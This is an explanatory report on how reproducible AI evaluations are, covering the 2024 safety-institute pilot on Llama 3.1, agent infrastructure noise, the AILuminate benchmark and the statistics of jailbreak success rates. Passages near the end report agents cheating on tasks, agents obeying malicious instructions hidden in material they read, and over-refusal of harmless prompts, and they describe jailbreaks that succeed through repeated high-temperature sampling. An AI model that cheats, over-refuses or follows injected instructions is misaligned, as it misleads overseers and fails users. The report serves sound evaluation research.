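Benchmarks are much cheaper to repeat than laboratory trials, which few teams could afford to run twice just to check the result. In October and November 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public questions. Their first scores on school mathematics differed by more than 5 percentage points.

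*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this pilot, which came before the network's joint tests of languages and agents. The network wanted to learn how institutes could test together, so it used ordinary academic benchmarks, even though strong models had probably mastered two of them. Experts from the three institutes met weekly and recorded the settings they chose.

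### Eighty answers on a mathematics test

GSM8K consists of word problems at primary-school level. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The US and Singapore even used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were the furthest apart:

| Institute | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
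| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Chance can't explain the 6.5-point gap between the US and Singapore scores. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so at a score of 95% the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,300), or 0.6 percentage points. The gap is more than six times the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the institutes had equally good set-ups and separate samples of questions, a gap that large would occur less than once in a billion tries. Even this calculation overstates the role of chance, because the institutes all used the same questions, so chance differences could come only from randomness between runs.

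The institutes shared their code and the model's raw answers, read the answers together and found two causes of the different scores. One was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. For example, a parser written to match "1200" may reject "$1,200" even though the model solved the problem. The other was the token limit. A model that reaches it while still reasoning never states an answer, so it gets no credit. After the institutes aligned their set-ups, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, or about 80 questions.

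Researchers can tell such causes apart by checking the raw answers. If the US scoring program gives Singapore's answers a higher score than Singapore's own program does, the parsers differ. If both programs reject the same answers, and those answers stop mid-sentence, the token limit is the cause.

Singapore could hardly have noticed the problem from its own score. The 95% interval around 89.9% is narrow, running from about 88% to 91%, but it misses the corrected score by almost 5 points.

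However, agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than agreement from the start, because teams look hardest for faults when their score stands out and tend to stop once it doesn't. If all three institutes had used a parser with the same fault, they would have agreed at once and had no reason to read the answers. A smaller gap also remained, with the UK 1.6 points below the US. With separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, and even less often with shared questions. The UK may have used different worked examples, which could explain the gap.

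### Three prompts for one reading test

SQuAD2.0 is a set of questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, which tests whether the model makes one up. The *F1 score* measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "14 October 1066" and the model answers "1066", P is 1, R is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.

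| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

This time the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently to see how much the prompts mattered. The UK and US scores had margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, so the 9.4-point gap between them was not due to chance either.

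The results don't show which change helped, because the US test differed from the UK test in both its instructions and its use of written reasoning. To separate the effects of examples, reasoning and instructions, the institutes would have needed to test all eight combinations. Detailed instructions might also raise the score without the model understanding the passages any better, for instance if they include a direction to copy whole phrases.

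Each of the three scores is a fair measurement of the model with a particular prompt, so debugging could not have settled which was right. The institutes found it more informative to report the spread of results across prompts. A reader who saw only "73.3 ± 0.4" would not know that another prompt could raise the score by nine points.

### Variation within a team and between teams

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with laboratories that get different results from the same sample. It splits the variance of their results in two:

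variance across teams = variance within a team + variance between teams.

Adding cases shrinks only the first term, which is the square of a team's standard error. The second term is the between-team variance from the random-effects meta-analysis.

Suppose a model's failure rate averages 10% across protocols, and differences in protocol shift it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each team draws its own cases and runs each one once:

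| Cases per team | Standard deviation within a team | Standard deviation across teams | Share of variance due to protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 50% |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 99% |

Going from 1,000 cases to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the teams' scores by only about 0.1 points. With 20 cases, giving every team the same protocol would also help little, reducing the standard deviation from 7.3 points to 6.7. The two sources of variance are equal when the number of cases is p(1−p) divided by the between-team variance, which here is 0.09/0.0009, or 100. Differences in protocol matter more than sampling error only above that number. Three successes in ten runs of a cyber range have a standard error of about 15 points,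 so protocols would have to differ a great deal to matter as much.

The first GSM8K scores, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and sampling error could account for at most 0.7. Subtracting the variances leaves a between-team standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which fell to about 0.7 after the corrections. These estimates are rough because there were only three teams. If team scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.4-point standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 21 points.

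Using the same cases brings teams' scores closer together, but it also hides part of the error. If every team uses the same 20 cases and these happen to be mild, all the teams will report a failure rate that is too low and agree with one another.

### Memory limits and agent software

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. In the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on this benchmark did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test machines. Anthropic's system ended a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

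Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks under six resource limits, from the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut machine faults from 5.8% to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut faults by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software and run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less. A tight limit therefore favours models that use less memory, and changing the limit can change which model scores higher.

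The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because its service slows down when busy, but hasn't measured this formally.

Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the benchmark. In version 4.0, every task has an eight-hour time limit, and agents run into fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Testers can now also tell from the version number which old results they can still use. If the first digit changes, they have to run their models again. If only the second changes, they can regrade the old runs, and if only the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

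Agents also need a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. If each scaffold attempted each task once, a four-task difference can't give a p-value below 0.125. Token use per solved task differed much more, by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, that could easily lead to different success rates.

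Measuring such effects requires repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores can shift by several points between runs of an unchanged set-up.

Providers can also introduce differences by serving a model with faulty or compressed software. To catch this, NAAIMES advises testers to compare their results on a small exploratory set with the developer's published scores, but the two to five items it suggests are far too few. If the developer reports 90% and a badly served copy would score 80%, the bad copy gets all five items right 33% of the time, compared with 59% for a good copy. Detecting the drop with 80% power takes about 85 items. The check may also bias independent results towards the developer's, because testers will search for errors only when the scores differ.

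### Uniform grading and flexible prompting

Having every team follow the same protocol exactly could reduce these effects, but it can also put some models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks with a prompt that suits them. With the common prompt, the first model scores 58%, while the second, which the prompt suits poorly, scores 40%. Every team that uses this prompt will get similar results and wrongly conclude that the second model is less capable.

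NAAIMES therefore distinguishes between grading and prompting. Testers should always grade different models by the same criteria, since otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to find out. They have to keep the prompt fixed to learn which model responds better to it, but if they want to know what each model can do, they have to look for a prompt that works for that model.

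Uniform settings can put some models or languages at a disadvantage. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit its output limit. The benchmark's makers say a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but they had not switched it on. In the 2024 pilot, the US institute ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did best in English. The worked examples were in English for every language, so the model may have been capable of higher scores in the others.

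Flexible prompting is usually better for testing dangerous capabilities, because an attacker won't stick to a standard prompt. But the score then depends partly on the tester's effort. If a developer spends a month refining prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the gap between the scores will partly reflect the extra work.

One compromise is to standardise the effort instead of the prompt. Each model would get the same number of trial prompts, the same engineering time and the same token budget, and the tester would choose its best prompt using tasks that are separate from the final test. Separate tasks are needed because the prompt that scores highest is often just the luckiest. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and the tester tries each on 20 tasks, the highest score will average about 67%. The tester could also report each model's score with a standard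 prompt to show how much of the result depends on tuning.

Grading two models the same way can still favour one of them. A parser may misread one model's way of writing numbers more often than another's, and the model grader in the Japanese chat tests missed a larger share of one model's unacceptable answers than of the other's. Testers need to check a shared grader's accuracy separately for each model.

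### What the official guidance requires

The institutes in the pilot discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Official guidance has since become much more detailed, but it mostly lists what testers should consider and document, and leaves the choice of protocol to them.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, which roughly means that their conclusions are sound for the test itself and hold outside it. Developers must draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Testers must have enough time (the code gives at least 20 working days as an example),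 enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Appendix 3 sets no minimum number of runs and no limit on how far two teams' results may differ. It also doesn't apply to the lighter tests that developers run throughout a model's life. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the code's elicitation requirements. The practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in weapons tests. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has a pass@5 of 67%, so two developers could both elicit a model thoroughly but publish very different numbers if only one reports pass@5.

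Differences in set-up could affect whether a model gets an independent test. The code normally requires outside evaluators, but it exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already accepted. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A parsing fault like the one in the pilot could make a more capable model appear to meet that condition. The code calls for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error. But for two models that each score around 95% on GSM8K, a margin based only on sampling error would be about 1.7 points, too small to cover a fault that changes a score by 6 points.

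In the US, NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models with five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want testers to vary prompt wording, data formats and the faults an agent encounters.

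A single team can deliberately vary its test setup to estimate some of the differences that would otherwise appear only between teams. If the UK institute had tried all three SQuAD2.0 prompts, it could have reported a range of 73 to 83 by itself. But testing five prompts five times each takes 25 runs per task, which few testers could manage for tasks that last hours.

Network members discussed best practice in San Diego in late 2025, and UK AISI published the resulting list in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, uncertainty estimates, quality checks and enough documentation for others to repeat them. These principles are sensible, but two institutes could follow all of them and still get 73.3 and 82.7 on the same reading test. Members had not agreed which measures testers should put first when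 resources are short, or how flexible report templates should be.

The network's best-practice document of July 2026 is more specific about prompts, settings and logs, but it excludes red-teaming (in which testers try to break a model's safeguards), uplift studies, and tests of agents and propensity. Many of the tests with the fewest cases are of these kinds, including the cyber ranges with ten runs per model and Anthropic's trials with six to twelve people per group. NAAIMES says many of the document's practices also apply to agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

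*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks testers to disclose the purpose of a test, its methods, the model's settings and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for a faulty parser, so readers also need the details of the set-up.

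For dangerous subjects, publishing those details may be unsafe. ISED suggests giving the public a general description and sharing sensitive material only with trusted bodies such as government institutes. It also recommends holding back part of a benchmark so that developers can't train on it. Both precautions leave fewer teams able to repeat a test, so differences between teams may be hardest to measure for the most serious risks.

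### Do common protocols improve agreement?

UK AISI says that agreement between institutes on measurement methods "should enhance comparability", but it offers no measurements to support this. The pilot comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, with the variance of the three GSM8K scores falling to one fifteenth of its earlier value after the corrections. But with only three teams, a standard test of whether the variance had fallen gives a p-value of 0.06, even assuming the two sets of scores are independent. The convincing evidence came from reading the model's answers, which revealed specific faults.

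That supports shared debugging more than shared protocols. The institutes had already agreed on the model, the benchmark and the style of prompt, and the two that also shared worked examples disagreed the most. In the later fraud tests, the teams shared tasks and a testing platform but still differed in grading. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fewer errors than its predecessor, but its makers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Fewer errors in their own runs don't show that different teams now get closer results.

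A direct test would have some teams evaluate a model with their own protocols and others with a common one. Suppose the common protocol halves the standard deviation between teams. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 15 teams in each group, even if every team ran enough cases to make its sampling error negligible, and the network has only ten members. Each member could use its own protocol first and then the common one, which might require fewer teams, but members could also do better in the second round because of what they learned in the first.

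In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that takes another approach. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the agency will test models itself, using sealed data and common scoring. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Using a single tester removes differences between teams, but if NIST's software misread a model's answers, no second score would reveal the mistake. Another institute could check the results only if NIST gave it access to the sealed data, and each additional copy makes it harder to keep the questions out of future training data.

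## AILuminate and shared safety benchmarks

Most teams lack the resources to write hundreds of test cases for every risk, but many can share a large set written by someone else. AILuminate is one such set, for testing chatbots. MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of a project for testing computing speed, developed it with the non-profit AI Verify Foundation. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium has tested 109 models with AILuminate and its offshoots.

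### A thousand prompts per hazard

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and the other half imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each conversation ends after one answer.

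MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, while the other is the official test and stays secret. The MLCommons website calls the practice set public, but Ghosh and colleagues explain that only 10% of it is freely available and developers have to request the rest.

A test of this size is far more precise than one with 20 cases:

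| | 20 prompts | 1,000 prompts (one hazard) | 12,000 prompts (all hazards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin at a failure rate of 10% | ±13 points | ±1.9 points | ±0.5 points |
| Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures | 14% | 0.3% | 0.025% |
| Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 1% | 82% | 0.004% | practically zero |

These figures assume independent prompts, but MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others. If each original had produced five prompts with a correlation of 0.3 (invented values), 1,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 450 independent ones. The margin of error for one hazard would then be 2.8 points, still less than a quarter of the margin with 20 prompts.

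The margins also leave out grading errors, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of uncertainty. Several language models grade the answers together, and MLCommons keeps their identities secret so that developers can't build the grader into their own systems. The consortium tuned the graders to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues calculate an error band from both kinds of mistake and warn that the band can cover more than one grade.

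### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate's score is the percentage of answers that break its rules. To turn this into a grade, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers break the rules |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
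| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

For the reference, MLCommons takes the two safest models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems from 2024: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its answers.

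The bands are wide, so sampling error rarely changes a grade with 1,000 prompts. In the consortium's draft benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the boundaries are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A model exactly as safe as the reference should be graded Good. Even if the reference rate were known perfectly, such a model would get a different grade about 35% of the time with 20 prompts, but almost never with 1,000 independent prompts.

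A system can get a good grade despite a high failure rate. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a page from an unfinished Chinese version, allows a system graded Very Good to fail up to 29.8% of prompts on weapons of mass destruction. A system could give unacceptable answers to 80% of those prompts and still be graded Good. No system could be graded Poor, because that requires a failure rate more than three times the reference rate, which would exceed 100%. Some of these failures may be false alarms by the grader, but anyone deciding whether to release a system needs the failure rate as well as the grade.

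Ghosh and colleagues argue that grading errors matter less for grades than for scores, because the reference system's score has the same bias. That would be true if the grader inflated every failure rate by the same proportion, but false alarms inflate low rates proportionally more than high ones, which pulls grades towards the middle. For example, if the reference has a true failure rate of 4%, a grader that catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would report 8.6%. A model with a true rate of 1% would score 5.9%, which is 0.69 times the reference's score, so it would be graded Good instead of Very Good. A model with a true rate of 16% would score 19.4% and be graded Fair instead of Poor.

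With that grader, even a perfectly safe model would miss the top grade, because 5% of its responses would be marked unsafe, fifty times the limit for Excellent. None of the 15 systems was graded Excellent, but without the error rates of AILuminate's grader, nobody can tell how much its errors contributed to that result.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Because all the models in a shared benchmark answer the same prompts, testers can compare them one prompt at a time. Suppose Model A gives 100 unsafe answers to the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, and Model B gives 80:

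| | Model B unsafe | Model B safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model A unsafe | 60 | 40 |
| Model A safe | 20 | 880 |

If the models had answered separate sets of prompts, the difference of two percentage points would have a standard error of 1.3 points and a p-value of 0.12. With common prompts, the standard error falls to 0.8 points. Only the 60 prompts on which the models disagree help show which is safer, because both models had the same result on each of the other 940. If the models were equally safe, the 60 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time.

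Miller gives a formula for this gain. If the two scores have standard errors a and b, and r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(a² + b² − 2rab).

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points when the models answer separate questions, where the correlation is zero, and 2.5 points when they answer the same questions with a correlation of 0.5. Using the same questions therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions for both models would. Miller recommends publishing each difference with its standard error and the correlation.

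The same safety questions do seem to be hard for different models. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* analyses the answers of 81 language models with a Rasch model, which gives each language model a single ability and each prompt a single difficulty. On answers the lab had held back for testing, the Rasch model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 90% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences between the language models, but a single difficulty for each prompt would help little if difficulty varied greatly from one language model to another.

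Prompt-by-prompt comparison requires the individual results. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes them for XSTest, but MLCommons publishes grades and keeps its official prompts secret, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for AILuminate. MLCommons could publish the differences and their standard errors without revealing its prompts.

For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons first measures a system's ordinary safety, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports the change, which it calls the Resilience Gap. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. The other four kept the same grade.

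### One attempt or fifty

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. Many don't follow a common protocol, and the number of attempts can change the result greatly. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Two teams could therefore report 1% and 39% for the same model without either making a mistake. As with pass@k on the hacking tasks, converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the successes are spread over the requests.

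*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found such mismatches in published comparisons. Huang and colleagues had reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 combinations of settings, and a classifier picked the most harmful one. A request that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference in success rates may reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the methods.

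Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, and the best one succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B. In their baseline, which tried each plain request once, 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreak methods scored below 60%.

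In another experiment with 100 requests, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, so repeated attempts succeeded on many more requests even though the average hardly changed.

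Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. The types of request, the attacker's resources and the rule for combining attempts help define the quantity. Accuracy depends on prompts that really are harmful and a grader that doesn't favour one model or method.

A shared benchmark can at least set the same number of attempts for every model. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon obeyed such instructions within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time.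 If the attacks were independent and all the scenarios equally difficult, the rates for a single attack would be about 0.2% and 17%. Both pairs of numbers rank the models in the same order, but a reader who compared Nemotron's 17% with another model's score over 15 attacks would badly underestimate Nemotron's weakness.

### How a precise score can mislead

Contamination occurs when developers train a model on a benchmark's public prompts, either deliberately or because the prompts are in text collected from the web. Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, gives contamination as a reason for withholding test questions. The effect of contamination on safety scores is hard to measure because safety training that doesn't use the prompts raises scores too. Even a measured gap between public and private results can be ambiguous, as with the shorter time horizon that METR found for Claude Opus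 4.6 on private tasks.

AILuminate allows a cleaner check because its practice and official sets come from the same pool. If a model fails on 10% of prompts, its scores on the two sets of 12,000 independent prompts should differ by less than 0.8 percentage points in 95% of cases. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the model had learned those prompts. If a developer had trained only on the 1,200 freely available prompts, the gap between the model's scores on those prompts and on the official set would have to exceed about 1.8 points to be statistically significant.

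Benchmarks also become too easy, or *saturated*, when most models score near the maximum. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* covers 81 models and marks the test as saturated, and the lab marks XSTest the same way. If one model fails on 0.1% of such requests and another on 1%, both would get a perfect score on 100 prompts about a third of the time. AILuminate will have a similar problem if models approach its top grade. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% on one hazard, twice the limit for Excellent, would still get that grade about 41% of the time by failing on at most one of 1,000 prompts.

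A benchmark's faulty items affect every evaluation that uses it. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" requests based on the usage policies of large AI companies. The adult-content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the political category, over 80% of the time. Adding similar requests would have made that figure more precise without making it a better measure of safety.

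Shared graders cause the same kind of problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A grader can create a false difference between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. In an invented example, two models each fail 50% of the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. It reports failure rates of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because it catches more of the first model's failures and also marks more of its safe answers as failures. Every team that uses this grader would find the same false difference, so their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm it.

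A benchmark with sound prompts and accurate grading can still measure the wrong thing. A model that refused every request would have no failures on AILuminate and be graded Excellent, although it would be useless. Single-answer tests are also a poor guide to longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attack success rates in single-turn and multi-turn tests. The gap between them ranged from 35 points in one direction for Amazon's Nova Lite to 55 points in the other for Gemini 3 Pro, so a tester can't infer from a single-turn score whether the multi-turn rate will be higher or lower. A fixed list of prompts, whether it has 20 entries or 12,000, also can't adapt to the model being tested. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by PRISM Eval in which an automated attacker did adapt its prompts, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than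 five steps.

### Hidden sets, audits and renewal

Benchmark developers usually guard against contamination by keeping prompts private, as Scale AI does with some of the prompts for its FORTRESS benchmark. In October 2026, Scale AI published results from DualChem, a test of ambiguous chemistry questions that it developed with a centre at NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 withheld questions and that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. With 600 questions, that score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

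NIST's new programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, tests leading models on sealed data. Researchers can contribute unpublished datasets, and developers can volunteer their models for testing on the whole collection, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, starting with a small number of outside models and tasks. It warns that early results may not predict how a model will perform in other applications. The first tests use models that handle both images and text, and they mainly measure competence. The programme therefore shows how to run tests on withheld data but doesn't yet replace a benchmark of dangerous behaviour.

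Keeping the test prompts secret offers limited protection. Testers reach many commercial models through the developer's own service, so the hidden prompts pass through the developer's computers. MLCommons lists this as one way a benchmark can fail. Hidden prompts also can't be used to detect that a developer has tuned a model to the general style of the test, because the public prompts share that style. The consortium therefore forbids developers from studying its hazard topics and training a system to refuse them selectively, and it can ban offenders permanently. It relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce this rule.

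A large enough audit can find faulty items. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages. That is at most 750 checks, or about 16 per hazard in each language if spread evenly. If 10% of the prompts for one hazard were unrealistic, 16 checks would include none of them about 18% of the time. Prompts also need qualities other than realism. Chouldechova and colleagues found their faulty items by comparing each request with the written policy it was meant to break, which takes longer but tests what the score is supposed to measure.

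Adding harmless requests to a safety benchmark prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports how often models refuse the harmless ones. This refusal rate and the score on adversarial prompts both matter, because a developer can usually improve one by letting the other get worse.

Benchmark makers can replace saturated or leaked prompts with new ones. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve for this purpose and requires developers who advertise results from a retired version to call those results obsolete. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* reports that the company retired a leaderboard of 1,000 adversarial prompts in January 2025. But a change in scores may then come from the new prompts instead of the models. Testers can separate the two effects by running some older models on the new set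 or keeping part of the old set for a while. A model's AILuminate grade could also drop from Good to Fair without any change in its answers, because the reference system will probably improve.

### When to rely on a shared benchmark

A company choosing an English-language chatbot for the general public could reasonably rely on AILuminate instead of writing 20 prompts per hazard itself. The benchmark has far more prompts, and they resemble the requests the company is worried about. The company would have to use the system as MLCommons tested it, because a different filter or system prompt can change the result, as Mistral Large's two grades show. It would also need a result for that system, which may not be available. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, whose developers had prohibited testing or asked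 for their results to be left out.

For a rough calculation of how closely the benchmark has to match the company's own use, suppose the true failure rate in that use is about 10%. A test of 20 suitable cases is typically off by 6.7 points. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of only about 0.9 points, but it may measure a slightly different rate. The benchmark is more accurate on average if the two rates differ by less than about 6.6 points. If the company could run 100 cases of its own, the benchmark would have to be within 2.8 points, and with 300 cases, within 1.4. The gaps Cisco found between single-turn and multi-turn attacks are many times larger than any of these limits.

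A shared benchmark can therefore supplement but not replace a team's own tests when the team is worried about agents, long conversations, expert attackers or a language the benchmark doesn't cover. The same is true of dangerous capabilities, where testers have to adapt their prompts to the model. A newer benchmark may cover the right risk but still be small. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker tests whether agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, a difference too large for the choice of scenarios to explain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, but a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the ranking of Opus and Astra could depend on a single scenario.

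A small local test can also show whether the shared score applies to a team's own use. If a model fails on 10% of a benchmark's prompts and the team sees two failures in 20 of its own cases, the results agree, though the team's true rate could still be anywhere from 3% to 30%. If the true rate were 10%, six or more failures in 20 would happen only about 1% of the time. A team that saw that many would have good reason to distrust the benchmark for its purpose and spend its remaining budget on more of its own cases.
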